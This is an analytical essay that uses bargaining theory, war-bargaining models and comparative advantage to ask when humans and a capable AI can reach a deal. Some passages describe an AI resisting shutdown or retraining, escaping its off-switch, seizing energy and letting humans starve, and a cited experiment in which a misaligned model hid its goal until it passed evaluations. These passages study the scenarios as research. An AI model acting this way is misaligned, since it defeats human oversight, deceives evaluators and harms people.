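# When no deal between humans and an increasingly capable AI agent can exist

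## The condition for a deal to exist

In bargaining theory, two parties can agree to keep working together only if what they produce together is worth at least as much as the total they would get by leaving. If an AI became able to do well without people, its payoff from leaving could in principle grow so large that no split of the joint product would satisfy both the AI and the humans it works with.

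An AI can be treated as a party to a bargain without assuming that it is conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) defines the systems it covers by their ability to pursue high-level goals through complex plans carried out over long periods. Consciousness is not part of the definition. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes that an AI system acts as though it had goals, which may differ from those its developers intended. Economists similarly infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases without making claims about their inner lives. If an AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it, and the arithmetic below applies to those people instead. Treating humans as one party is a simplification, since some people may have far more to bargain with than others.

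### Exit payoffs, joint value and surplus

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains the basic ideas with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they have £20,000 of gains to divide. Now suppose the housing market picks up, and Aruna values the house at £80,000 but Mohan values it at £75,000. A sale would then produce no gains to divide, so no price suits both of them, even if neither is stubborn or mistaken.

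The same ideas apply to humans and an AI. A party's *exit payoff* is what it gets if there is no agreement. Economists also call it the outside option or the disagreement payoff, and negotiators call it the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The *participation constraint* is the requirement that an agreement give a party at least its exit payoff. The *joint value* is the most the two parties can produce together under the agreement, after subtracting whatever the relationship itself uses up or forbids, such as the resources used for human oversight and the value lost to limits on what the AI may do. If humans and an AI together produce 110 and oversight uses up 10, the joint value is 100. The *surplus* is the joint value minus the sum of the two exit payoffs. The *bargaining set* contains every division of the joint value that satisfies both participation constraints.

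Write V for the joint value, a for the AI's exit payoff, h for the humans' exit payoff and s for the AI's share. The AI accepts only if s ≥ a. The humans receive V − s, so they accept only if V − s ≥ h, which is the same as s ≤ V − h. A deal therefore needs a share lying between a and V − h, and such a share exists exactly when

V ≥ a + h.

A deal can exist only if the joint value V is at least the sum of the AI's exit payoff a and the humans' exit payoff h. The range of shares open to the AI has width V − a − h, which is the surplus, so the choice of terms narrows as the surplus shrinks. If the surplus is negative, the bargaining set is empty.

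When the surplus is exactly zero, only one division is acceptable to both parties, and it leaves them indifferent between staying and leaving. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI language agents as negotiators, does not count this as a deal. It requires an agreement to be strictly better than walking away for every party, on the grounds that an indifferent party may prefer to leave because of risk, effort or reputation. It also assigns a payoff of minus infinity to deal-breakers, which are outcomes a party refuses whatever it is offered in return. If one side regards every feasible form of the relationship as a deal-breaker, no deal can exist, however large the joint value.

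The condition also assumes that the parties can transfer value freely between them. Suppose the AI's exit payoff is 60, the humans' is 10, and only two arrangements are feasible. The first gives each side 50, and the second gives the AI 90 and the humans 5. Both totals exceed the combined exit payoff of 70, yet the AI rejects the first arrangement and the humans reject the second. A transfer of 10 from the humans to the AI would make the first arrangement acceptable to both, provided the humans had something to transfer that the AI valued.

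The following numerical examples show how improvements in the AI's outside prospects affect whether a deal can exist. They assume free transfers and keep the humans' exit payoff at 10.

| Joint value | AI's exit payoff | Surplus | Shares the AI could receive in a deal | What is left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 to 90 | 10 to 70 |
| 100 | 70 | 20 | 70 to 90 | 10 to 30 |
| 100 | 95 | −5 | none | no deal |
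| 300 | 280 | 10 | 280 to 290 | 10 to 20 |

With joint value fixed at 100, no deal is possible once the AI's exit payoff passes 90. But an AI that can do more alone may also produce more with humans. If the joint value rises to 300, a deal exists even when the AI's exit payoff is 280. A rising exit payoff therefore rules out a deal only if it grows more than the joint value, which depends on what humans add, the drawbacks of staying and what the AI would face if it left.

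### How the terms move before the last deal disappears

The existence condition doesn't determine which deal in the bargaining set the parties reach. One natural guess is that each side gets its exit payoff plus half the surplus. If the joint value is 100 and the humans' exit payoff is 10, the AI would get 60 when its own exit payoff is 30, and 80 when it is 70. Any increase in the AI's exit payoff would then raise what it gets from the deal by half that amount.

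Game theorists who model the haggling itself reach a different answer, known as the outside option principle. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) credits it to a 1986 paper by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. In the standard model, the parties take turns making offers. Each multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, so both lose from delay. A responder accepts any offer worth at least as much as rejecting it and making the next proposal. If each side takes a fraction x of the joint value when proposing, the responder's fraction 1 − x must equal d times x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). When d is 0.9, the proposer takes about 53 percent. As the parties become more patient, d approaches 1 and the split becomes nearly even.

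An exit payoff affects this calculation only if the party that has it would use it. If the AI can expect 50 by staying, the humans can ignore a threat to leave for 30, because leaving would make the AI 20 worse off. If the AI could get 70 by leaving, the humans must offer it 70, but they need not offer more. Muthoo makes the same point about house prices. If Aruna would have sold a house to Mohan for £60,000, a rival offer of £59,000 does not change the price, while a rival offer above £60,000 raises the price to that offer (plus, perhaps, a penny).

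When both parties are equally patient, their joint value is 100 and the humans' exit payoff is 10, the AI therefore gets 50 as long as its own exit payoff is below 50. If its exit payoff is between 50 and 90, the AI gets exactly that amount and humans get the rest. At 70, for example, humans get 30, which is their exit payoff plus the entire surplus of 20. Above 90, there is no deal. If the joint value is 300 and the AI's exit payoff is 280, the AI gets 280 and humans get 20.

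The terms are therefore a poor gauge of how close the parties are to separation. The AI's exit payoff could rise from 0 to 50 without changing the split. Above 50, each further unit would reduce the humans' share by one unit. Humans who watched only the terms would get no warning during the first half of the rise.

The principle applies only when a party must choose to leave for good to collect its exit payoff. Muthoo distinguishes this from an *inside option*, which is what a party gains while the dispute continues, such as the benefit Aruna gets from living in her unsold house. An AI that kept running and accumulating resources during a dispute would have an inside option, which could improve its terms even if leaving outright were unattractive. A risk that talks collapse by accident has a similar effect. In Muthoo's example, a collapse would bring Aruna a profit of £3,000 and Mohan £7,000,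 so they bargain over only the remaining £10,000. Splitting that equally puts the price at £58,000. If Aruna's profit after a collapse were £8,000 instead, the equal-split price would be £60,500, even though £8,000 is less than the £10,000 she would have made from an even split of the original gains.

In theory, too, rational play may not lead to the principle. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more. The lower-value buyer serves as the seller's outside option. The principle predicts a price of half the higher value or all of the lower value, whichever is greater. But when strategies may depend on the history of the negotiation, Abreu and Manea find that a patient seller can obtain anything from half the higher value to all of it, and that wasteful delay and sale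 to the lower-value buyer are also possible. Extra restrictions on behavior restore the principle, including one that rules out a seller approaching a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. The principle is therefore a good first approximation, but it is more fragile than the existence condition, which doesn't depend on a theory of bargaining.

### What happens in the laboratory

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two competing predictions about how exit payoffs affect a deal. The first was that the parties start from their exit payoffs and split the surplus. The second, from the strategic analysis, was that an exit payoff is irrelevant unless it is worth taking. The experimenters assigned exit payoffs to bargainers at random and let a bargainer leave only when responding to an offer. The results favored the second prediction.

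In a later replication, *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues ran sessions with 264 business students in Oslo in 2021 and 2022, of whom 136 bargained with valuable exit options. Each pair divided a pie of 80 units that shrank by 10 percent after every rejected offer. Each person had an exit option of 20 or 60, more extreme values than in the original experiment. As in 1989, only the responder could leave. If the responder left, they collected their exit option, the proposer got nothing, and the rest of the pie was lost. In one version of the game the options were assigned at random, and in the other the students who did better on a code-breaking task got the larger ones.

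An option of 20 is a quarter of the pie, so when both people hold one, the principle predicts that it will have no effect and that the responder will get about 47 percent. Responders in those pairs came close to that, averaging 48 percent with random options and 47 percent with earned ones. For a responder with an option of 60, the principle predicts 75 percent. Those responders also came close, averaging between 70 and 75 percent depending on the version and on the proposer's option.

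Part of the fit is automatic, though, because many responders walked out, and one who leaves with 60 gets 75 percent of the pie by construction. Among pairs that reached agreement when only the responder held the large option, the responder's average share was 66 percent in the random version and 63 percent in the earned one, so some responders evidently accepted less than they would have got by leaving. The model also fails when the proposer holds the large option. In the equilibrium that Brekke and colleagues derive, a proposer with an option of 60 concedes only 25 percent to a responder with an option of 20. Responders got 52 percent in one version and 42 percent in the other. A strong exit option seems to have changed the split mainly when its holder could take it immediately.

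Older evidence supports the theory less well. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, exit options, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and people without an exit option demanded more than predicted. Differences in predicted outcomes were still associated with differences in behavior. All of these subjects were human, and there is no strong reason to expect an AI to share their sense of a fair split.

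### No deal, a missed deal and a bad deal

In the Oslo experiment, responders left in 26 percent of games with random outside options and 41 percent of games with earned ones, even though a deal was possible in every game. Leaving paid the responder at most 60 and the proposer nothing, out of a pie of 80, so each exit wasted at least a quarter of the total. Brekke and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two sides had conflicting ideas of fairness, with proposers offering close to an even split to responders who could get more by leaving.

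This is a missed deal, and it is easy to confuse with the case in which no deal exists, because both end without an agreement. Experimenters can tell the two apart because they chose the payoffs, but doing so outside the laboratory is much harder. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) designed a game about missed deals. One player claims a share of a cake while the other simultaneously either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment. The first player must guess how much to claim without making the second opt out, and gets nothing if the claim is too high.

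Private information is a common cause of missed deals. Suppose the AI's exit payoff is 70 and the joint value is 100, but humans believe the exit payoff is 40 and offer an even split. The AI leaves, and a surplus of 20 is wasted. The AI could announce its true exit payoff, but an AI with an exit payoff of 40 would also have reason to claim 70. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* shows that when the parties' exit payoffs are private and independent of each other, any procedure that never wastes value must give each party an expected payoff that does not depend on its exit payoff. So a procedure that rewards a party for having a better exit payoff must sometimes waste value.

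Commitment tactics can also prevent a deal. Muthoo borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which union leaders stir up their members to insist on a wage of $2 so that the leaders cannot accept less. If management has committed itself to a lower figure, the two sides may deadlock even though some wage would have been acceptable to both.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information can help parties reach a deal they would otherwise miss. Muthoo suggests, for example, that a union could find out what a firm can pay more cheaply by seeing its accounts than by striking. When the surplus is negative, even perfectly informed and reasonable parties would not make a deal unless the joint value or the exit payoffs changed.

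Even if humans and an AI reach a deal without conflict or waste, humans can still end up worse off than they were before AI existed (the *pre-AI baseline*). This baseline can be higher than their exit payoff once AI exists, because an AI that no longer cooperates with humans may fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni stresses that bargaining protects only the exit payoff, not what a party had before the other party came along.

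Suppose the pre-AI baseline is 40, the humans' exit payoff is 10, and the joint value is 100. Once the AI's exit payoff exceeds 60, every possible deal leaves humans below the baseline, because less than 40 remains for them. Deals remain possible until that payoff exceeds 90. Between 60 and 90, humans are right to accept a deal, since refusing would leave them with 10, but they are still poorer than before. Growth in the joint value does not necessarily fix this. If the joint value rises to 300 and the AI's exit payoff to 280, a deal is possible again, but humans get at most 20.

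The pre-AI baseline is open to dispute as a standard. Mohseni adopts it because people who hope for lasting mutual benefit between humans and AI appeal to it, and does not claim that it measures fairness. The baseline helps show what humans would lose once no deal was possible. If the AI could leave without taking anything from humans, the human exit payoff would be the full 40. Deals would then end sooner, at an AI exit payoff of 60 instead of 90, but humans would keep what they had before AI. With an exit payoff of 10, humans would keep a deal for longer but lose three quarters of their former welfare when it ended.

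## Why greater capability alone does not rule out every deal

In the earlier example with a joint value of 100 and exit payoffs of 95 and 10, no deal to stay exists. But the two parties could still agree that each will do what it would have done alone. That agreement would be worth 105 in total, more than the 100 from staying, and would give each party exactly its exit payoff.

The reasoning holds for any exit payoffs that the parties could both receive. They can agree to do whatever they would do without an agreement, so the best agreement is worth at least the sum of the exit payoffs. Game theorists call this property superadditivity. Greater capability does not weaken the argument. If an AI became able to produce ten times as much alone, it could also produce ten times as much under an agreement that let it work alone.

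However, the agreement this argument guarantees may be an agreement to separate. If oversight and the other terms of staying together reduce the joint value below the sum of the exit payoffs, the two sides can agree only to separate. An agreement to do what would have happened anyway adds no value, so PieArena would not count it as a deal.

An agreement to separate peacefully is worth more when separating without one would start a conflict. Suppose a peaceful separation would give the AI 70 and the humans 10, but a conflict would reduce the AI's payoff by 8 and the humans' by 4. The exit payoffs are then 62 and 6. A peaceful separation is worth 80 in total, 12 more than the exit payoffs combined, and the two sides can divide that 12. Humans could get at most 18, because the AI would reject any deal that gave it less than 62.

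### The range that a costly fight leaves open

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when both could avoid the cost by settling beforehand. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B respectively.

A expects p − c_A from fighting, so it accepts any share x of at least that much. B expects 1 − p − c_B from fighting and would receive 1 − x from a settlement, so it accepts any x up to p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any share between p − c_A and p + c_B to a fight. This range is c_A + c_B wide.

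A party's probability of winning, p, affects where the range of possible settlements lies but not its width, as long as both ends fall between zero and the full value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, a party with an even chance of winning could settle for anything from 40 to 60. If its chance rose to 80 percent, the range would move to between 70 and 90. The weaker side would get worse terms, but the range would still be 20 wide.

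Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A dislike of risk widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Two parties that would rather have a sure 50 than an even chance of 100 would have a reason to settle even if fighting destroyed nothing and used no resources.

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. In one example, war destroys 20 percent of the resources in dispute, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. If the resources total 100, each side expects 40 from fighting. A settlement saves the 20 that war would destroy, so the AI's share could be anything from 40 to 60. If one side's chance of winning were 30 percent, the two sides would expect 24 and 56 from fighting, and a settlement would still save 20.

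A more capable AI might also win with smaller losses, which would narrow the range of possible deals. Goldstein leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than humans partly because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. If an AI were certain to win a war that destroyed only 1 of the 100, it would demand at least 99, so a deal would still exist but humans would get at most 1. Salib and Goldstein similarly focus on moderately powerful systems, because much stronger ones might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

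Trade can widen the range again. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that arm themselves and then choose between war and a settlement. If they fight, they lose the gains from trading with each other in addition to the other losses of war. Salib and Goldstein rely on a similar effect when they argue that giving AIs a right to make contracts would do more for peace than giving them a right not to be shut down. Protection from shutdown helps the AI roughly as much as it hurts humans, while each voluntary trade leaves both sides better off.

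### When staying costs more than parting

Fearon's result assumes that peace involves no losses. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, points out that only fighting could destroy value in the early bargaining models of war, so peace always left more to divide. Real peace can also bring losses. Rivals may spend heavily on arms, outsiders may impose sanctions until a dispute ends, and one side may take so much of the other's output that the other produces less. If these losses exceed those of war, no division of what peace leaves can satisfy both sides.

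The same can happen between humans and an AI even if leaving would be peaceful. Suppose they produce 95 together but use 20 of it for oversight, which leaves 75 to divide. If the AI could get 70 by leaving and the humans 10, their exit payoffs total 80, so no agreement to stay exists. Before oversight, they produce 15 more together than apart, so a deal is possible only if oversight uses no more than 15.

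Dropping the oversight altogether would raise the joint value to 95, well above 80, but humans oversee the AI because they cannot otherwise tell what it will do and cannot rely on its promises. Coe traces the costs of peace to the same two causes that Fearon gives for war, private information and promises that the parties cannot bind themselves to keep. A way to verify the AI's conduct that lowered the cost of oversight could therefore restore a deal without any change in what the AI can do. If the cost fell from 20 to 10, the joint value would be 85 and the surplus 5.

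Ongoing costs are easy to underestimate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 3 in every period has a present value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, which is more than a single fight costing 20. Coe uses this reasoning to explain the Iraq War that began in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States tried to contain Iraq with sanctions, nearby troops, no-fly zones and weapons inspections. In Coe's model, war follows if containment starts to look more expensive than war. The mechanism can fit a real case, but the fit depends on contestable assumptions, such as that containment could have kept Iraq's weapons program in check for as long as the United States paid for it.

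Precautions may also make further precautions necessary. In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it. That state then has less to lose from war, so its rival has reason to arm more, which in turn gives the first state reason to arm more. Oversight could have a similar effect if restrictions made staying in the deal less attractive to an AI and humans responded with more restrictions. If, for instance, each unit of oversight created a need for another half unit, an initial 10 units would grow to 20, enough to turn the surplus of 5 in the example above into a deficit of 5.

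Making it harder for the AI to leave is a poor substitute for making oversight less burdensome. Suppose humans kept the oversight at 20 but reduced the AI's exit payoff from 70 to 64. The exit payoffs would then total 74, below the joint value of 75, so a deal would exist. The AI would get between 64 and 65, at least 5 less than it could previously have got by leaving. Humans would get between 10 and 11, a gain of at most 1. Coe similarly argues that outside pressure that prevents a war can leave both sides worse off if it does nothing to reduce the burdens of peace.

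This calculation treats oversight only as a burden of the relationship. If a peaceful departure would expose humans to later attack, their exit payoff should be lower, which could make even burdensome oversight worthwhile.

### Goods that the parties cannot split

Some disputes seem to have only two outcomes. Suppose humans and an AI both want sole control of something worth 100 to whichever side has it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 20 percent of the value, so each expects 40. Giving control to either side leaves the other with nothing, which is worse than fighting, so neither outcome is acceptable to both, even though a settlement would save 20.

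Fearon's 1995 article describes several ways around this problem. One side can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses reportedly used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. In the example above, a coin toss would give each side an expected 50, which is better than 40.

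*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that when two sides dispute an indivisible prize and fighting would destroy part of its value, there is always a lottery that both prefer to war. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both prefer it. This holds even for parties that enjoy risk, because the lottery offers the same gamble without the damage.

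This reply also applies to deal-breakers, which rule out the lottery only when a party can avoid the dreaded outcome by refusing the deal. An AI that regarded losing control as infinitely bad would reject any lottery in which it might lose control. But it would have to reject a fight for the same reason, unless it was certain to win.

Transfers and lotteries have practical limits. Compensation works only if humans have enough of something the AI values. Drawing lots may also be politically impossible. Fearon notes that letting two princes alternate could in principle have settled the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, but this would have broken too many conventions. The most serious difficulty for human–AI disputes, though, is that the loser of a lottery must accept the result.

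### Promises and dividing lines

Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute would rather go to an arbitrator than pay for a trial with similar odds, but arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. Powell therefore treats indivisible goods as a commitment problem, in which an acceptable agreement exists but one side expects the other to break it.

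Control over an AI's off-switch is especially awkward to bargain over. Goldstein argues that this means bargaining over future power, since an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and one that escapes it becomes stronger. The same is true of an AI's freedom to improve itself, where even a small concession shifts power a little. If humans lost a coin toss over the off-switch, they would lose one of their main ways to enforce the rest of the agreement. An AI that expected to become much stronger could also have trouble convincing humans that it would keep to today's terms.

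Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about peace between humans and AI under current law. In their model, both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they end up fighting. Owners have reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has reason to resist. A contract that banned either side from destroying the other would not help, because the destroyed side could not sue for breach.

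An agreement to part ways also needs a clear dividing line. Goldstein illustrates the general problem with a choice between limited and total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A visible boundary can make that belief easier to sustain. Goldstein uses Thomas Schelling's example of an island, whose shoreline is an obvious place to stop.

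AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so familiar boundaries may not apply to them. Goldstein suggests that giving them physical territory could help. Territory might make a separation easier to define, but it would use up land that humans could want, and an AI spread across data centers in many countries might benefit little from a border.

### When both sides expect to win

A deal can seem impossible because the parties disagree about what would happen without one. Suppose each side thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of 100 units of resources. Each expects to get 65 percent of the remaining 80 units, or 52, by fighting, and will accept no less in a deal. The two demands add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both.

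Both sides cannot be right, however, because their true chances of winning add up to 100 percent. Their true expected payoffs from war therefore add up to 80, and a settlement would still save 20. The bargaining set is empty only according to their own estimates. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, no division looks acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − d).

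The following table shows how much confidence it takes to block a settlement if both sides are equally optimistic.

| Share of resources destroyed by war | Confidence above which no split seems acceptable |
|---|---|
| 40% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% |

A deal remains possible despite a large amount of overconfidence if war would be very destructive, but even slight optimism on both sides can prevent a settlement if war would do little damage. Greater AI capability could therefore make such mistakes more dangerous by making conflict less destructive, even though it would not eliminate the true bargaining range.

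Goldstein gives several reasons why the strength of AI systems may be hard to judge. A benchmark score cannot be converted into a probability of winning a war. Training produces strategies that developers did not write and may not understand, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. Humans and AI have also never fought a war. Such a war might be fought over information and computer networks instead of territory, at speeds that humans cannot match, and biological or chemical weapons might not harm the AI side.

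Uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal because, as Goldstein acknowledges, humans and an AI could both find the outcome hard to predict and still arrive at similar odds. But they might analyze the same evidence differently, and both might bluff. Humans might also treat victory as certain because they assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. In the example with 20 percent destruction, humans who were certain of winning would demand 80 percent. An AI that thought it had more than a 25 percent chance of winning would demand more than the remaining 20 percent, so no deal would seem possible.

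In the 1995 article, Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning a conflict, so lasting disagreement between them must come from private information. Sharing that information honestly could resolve the disagreement, but each side has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Revealing evidence of its strength can also weaken a side. For example, an AI that showed humans exactly how it would defeat their defenses would help them fix those defenses.

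Humans have an advantage that rival states lack, because developers can test an AI system many times before they have to bargain with it. How much they learn depends on whether the AI behaves honestly in the tests. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, which then decided to hide its true goal until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment concerned hidden goals, but an AI could have similar reasons to hide its strength.

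Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and AI systems that analyze information more like humans do. These steps may not help much if misjudgment is not the main obstacle to a deal. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and argues that misjudgment is a poor explanation for such long wars because the fighters would usually have learned each other's strength by then. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Shortly before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him.

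### The quantities that decide the matter

The effect of an AI's capability is easiest to see if peaceful separation is the starting point. Let P be what the parties would produce in total if they separated peacefully. Working together adds g to this amount, and staying costs c, so the joint value is P + g − c. If they separated without an agreement, a conflict would destroy k, so their exit payoffs would add up to P − k. The surplus from staying is the difference between these two amounts:

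(P + g − c) − (P − k) = g + k − c.

P, what the AI produces on its own, cancels out, so increasing it would not eliminate the surplus. Growing capability matters if it reduces what humans add (g), reduces the losses from conflict (k) or increases the burden of staying (c). An agreement to stay is possible when g + k is at least c, but staying is better than a peaceful separation only when g alone exceeds c. For example, if g is 15, k is 12 and c is 20, staying is worth 7 more than conflict, but a peaceful separation is worth 5 more than staying.

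Whether humans and an AI can make a deal, and whether they will keep it, therefore depends on:

- how much human work adds to what the AI could do alone
- what the AI would gain by leaving, and what a conflict would cost each side
- how much oversight and other restrictions cost
- how much humans can offer that the AI values, given its goals
- whether each side can rely on the other's promises as their relative power changes
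- how closely the two sides agree about what each would get without a deal

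## What human work still adds

Working together is better than a peaceful separation only if humans add more to an AI's output than is lost by staying together. Humans might still add something even if an AI could do every job better than they can. Economists' standard reason for thinking so is comparative advantage, an idea they first developed to explain trade between countries.

A party has an *absolute advantage* at a task if it can do the task more efficiently than others. It has a *comparative advantage* if it can do the task at a lower *opportunity cost*, meaning it gives up less to do it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the difference with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500 in legal fees, so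 she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants that AI may one day do every task better than humans, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, an AI can use one unit of computing power (*compute*) to do either an hour of patient care worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's hour with the patient is worth only $200. If the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus the value of whatever else the doctor could do with the hour.

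In both examples, the better worker is short of a resource that the worse worker does not use up. For Alice, that resource is time. An AI can copy itself, so time would not limit it in the same way, but every copy needs chips and electricity.

### When chips are scarce and when energy is scarce

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at every job involved in keeping its computers running. If a shortage of chips limits its search, any compute it uses to pilot maintenance robots is unavailable for finding primes. Humans do not need chips to live, so the AI gains by hiring them to look after its servers. In return, it can give them something it can easily provide, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine.

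If energy limits the search, the AI has no reason to hire anyone, because it would use less energy maintaining the servers itself than keeping a human worker alive. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. In their account, trade can last only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that human workers need little of, and only if the AI always has a valuable use for more of it.

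Smith makes the same exception for energy, but thinks other bottlenecks may keep compute scarce. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that this would last. Chips and chip factories may well be bottlenecks in the short term, but an economy can build more of them, unlike land or minerals. In the long run, the scarce resource may be energy or matter itself, so an AI could be short of chips at first and energy later.

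Smith thinks governments would probably stop AI owners from buying up so much energy that people starved, and calls in the 2026 repost for laws that keep data centers from using too much of the energy and land that humans need. If an AI could not use the reserved energy, it would lose nothing when humans used it, and comparative advantage would work as it does when chips are scarce. But Smith assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and lists an AI that gains control of its own means of production as a separate worry. Limits on energy use would protect human work only as long as someone could enforce them.

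### A worked example

Suppose an AI can do 100 maintenance jobs with one unit of compute, so a human who does one of them saves it 0.01 units. Suppose also that the energy, land and materials that support the human during the job could otherwise have provided 0.005 units of compute. Any payment worth between 0.005 and 0.01 units then covers the human's upkeep and leaves the AI better off than if it did the job itself.

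Now suppose the AI learns to do 300 maintenance jobs with one unit of compute. A human who does one job then saves the AI only about 0.0033 units, which is less than the 0.005 units that the human's upkeep displaces. The AI does better by taking over both the job and the resources. The break-even point is 200 jobs per unit.

Doubling the value of the AI's other work would not have this effect. If a unit of compute is worth $1,000 to the AI, then in the original case a human job saves $10 and displaces $5 of compute. If the AI finds better uses for compute and a unit becomes worth $2,000, the job saves $20 and displaces $10. The gain from hiring the human doubles, but whether there is a gain does not change. In general, if the AI can do n jobs per unit of compute and a human's upkeep displaces u units per job, hiring the human pays only if

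1/n > u.

The value of the AI's other work does not appear in this condition.

Smith argues that no amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer economy would keep finding more valuable uses for that compute. This is a good answer to critics who think cheap compute alone would make humans redundant. If humans use nothing the AI needs, u is zero and the condition holds however large n becomes. But if they compete with the AI for resources, the AI can end the trade by getting better at the jobs humans do.

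When it works with people, the AI may also have to explain the job, check the result and wait for a slower worker. If this used another 0.002 units of compute per job, the total would rise to 0.007, and trade would end once the AI could do about 143 jobs per unit of compute on its own, instead of 200.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Even when u is zero, an AI that could do a million jobs with one unit of compute would pay a person at most a millionth of a unit per job. A person could live on that only if it bought enough food and housing.

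### Why the cost of compute limits wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. Under these conditions, wages either tend toward the value of the compute that would replace the worker or stay below it.

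The reasoning is similar to that in the maintenance example. If an AI could do a job with 0.01 units of compute, no employer would pay a human more than the value of that compute to do it. But a worker who could do a job that would take the AI 0.03 units would switch to it, and could earn up to three times as much. If A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, and c is the compute needed to replace a worker in the job where that worker saves the most compute, the wage tends toward at most A × c.

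Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Producing energy may be bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, although humans may do some of it too. This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though that theory might suggest that humans and AI should each specialize. As Restrepo points out, the original theory of trade never required both countries to specialize. A country much larger than its partner may make both goods. Suppose that every product requires equal amounts of two kinds of work and that humans can supply only 100 units of one kind. If the AI did only the other kind, output could never rise above 100, however much compute it had. At some point the AI would do better to put some of its compute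 into the work humans were doing.

Humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it would not pay better, because if it did, employers would replace the workers with compute.

In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero, but workers' share of income tends to zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, which could eventually rise to 10⁵⁴. Even at the upper estimate for the brain, eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

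More optimistically, Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise output, so an efficient economy would already have done it. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks AI would limit this problem by helping to expand the supply of land and energy.

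In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that rare earth minerals and other materials may limit growth whatever AI can do. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, which leaves open whether workers would gain relative to today's partly automated economy.
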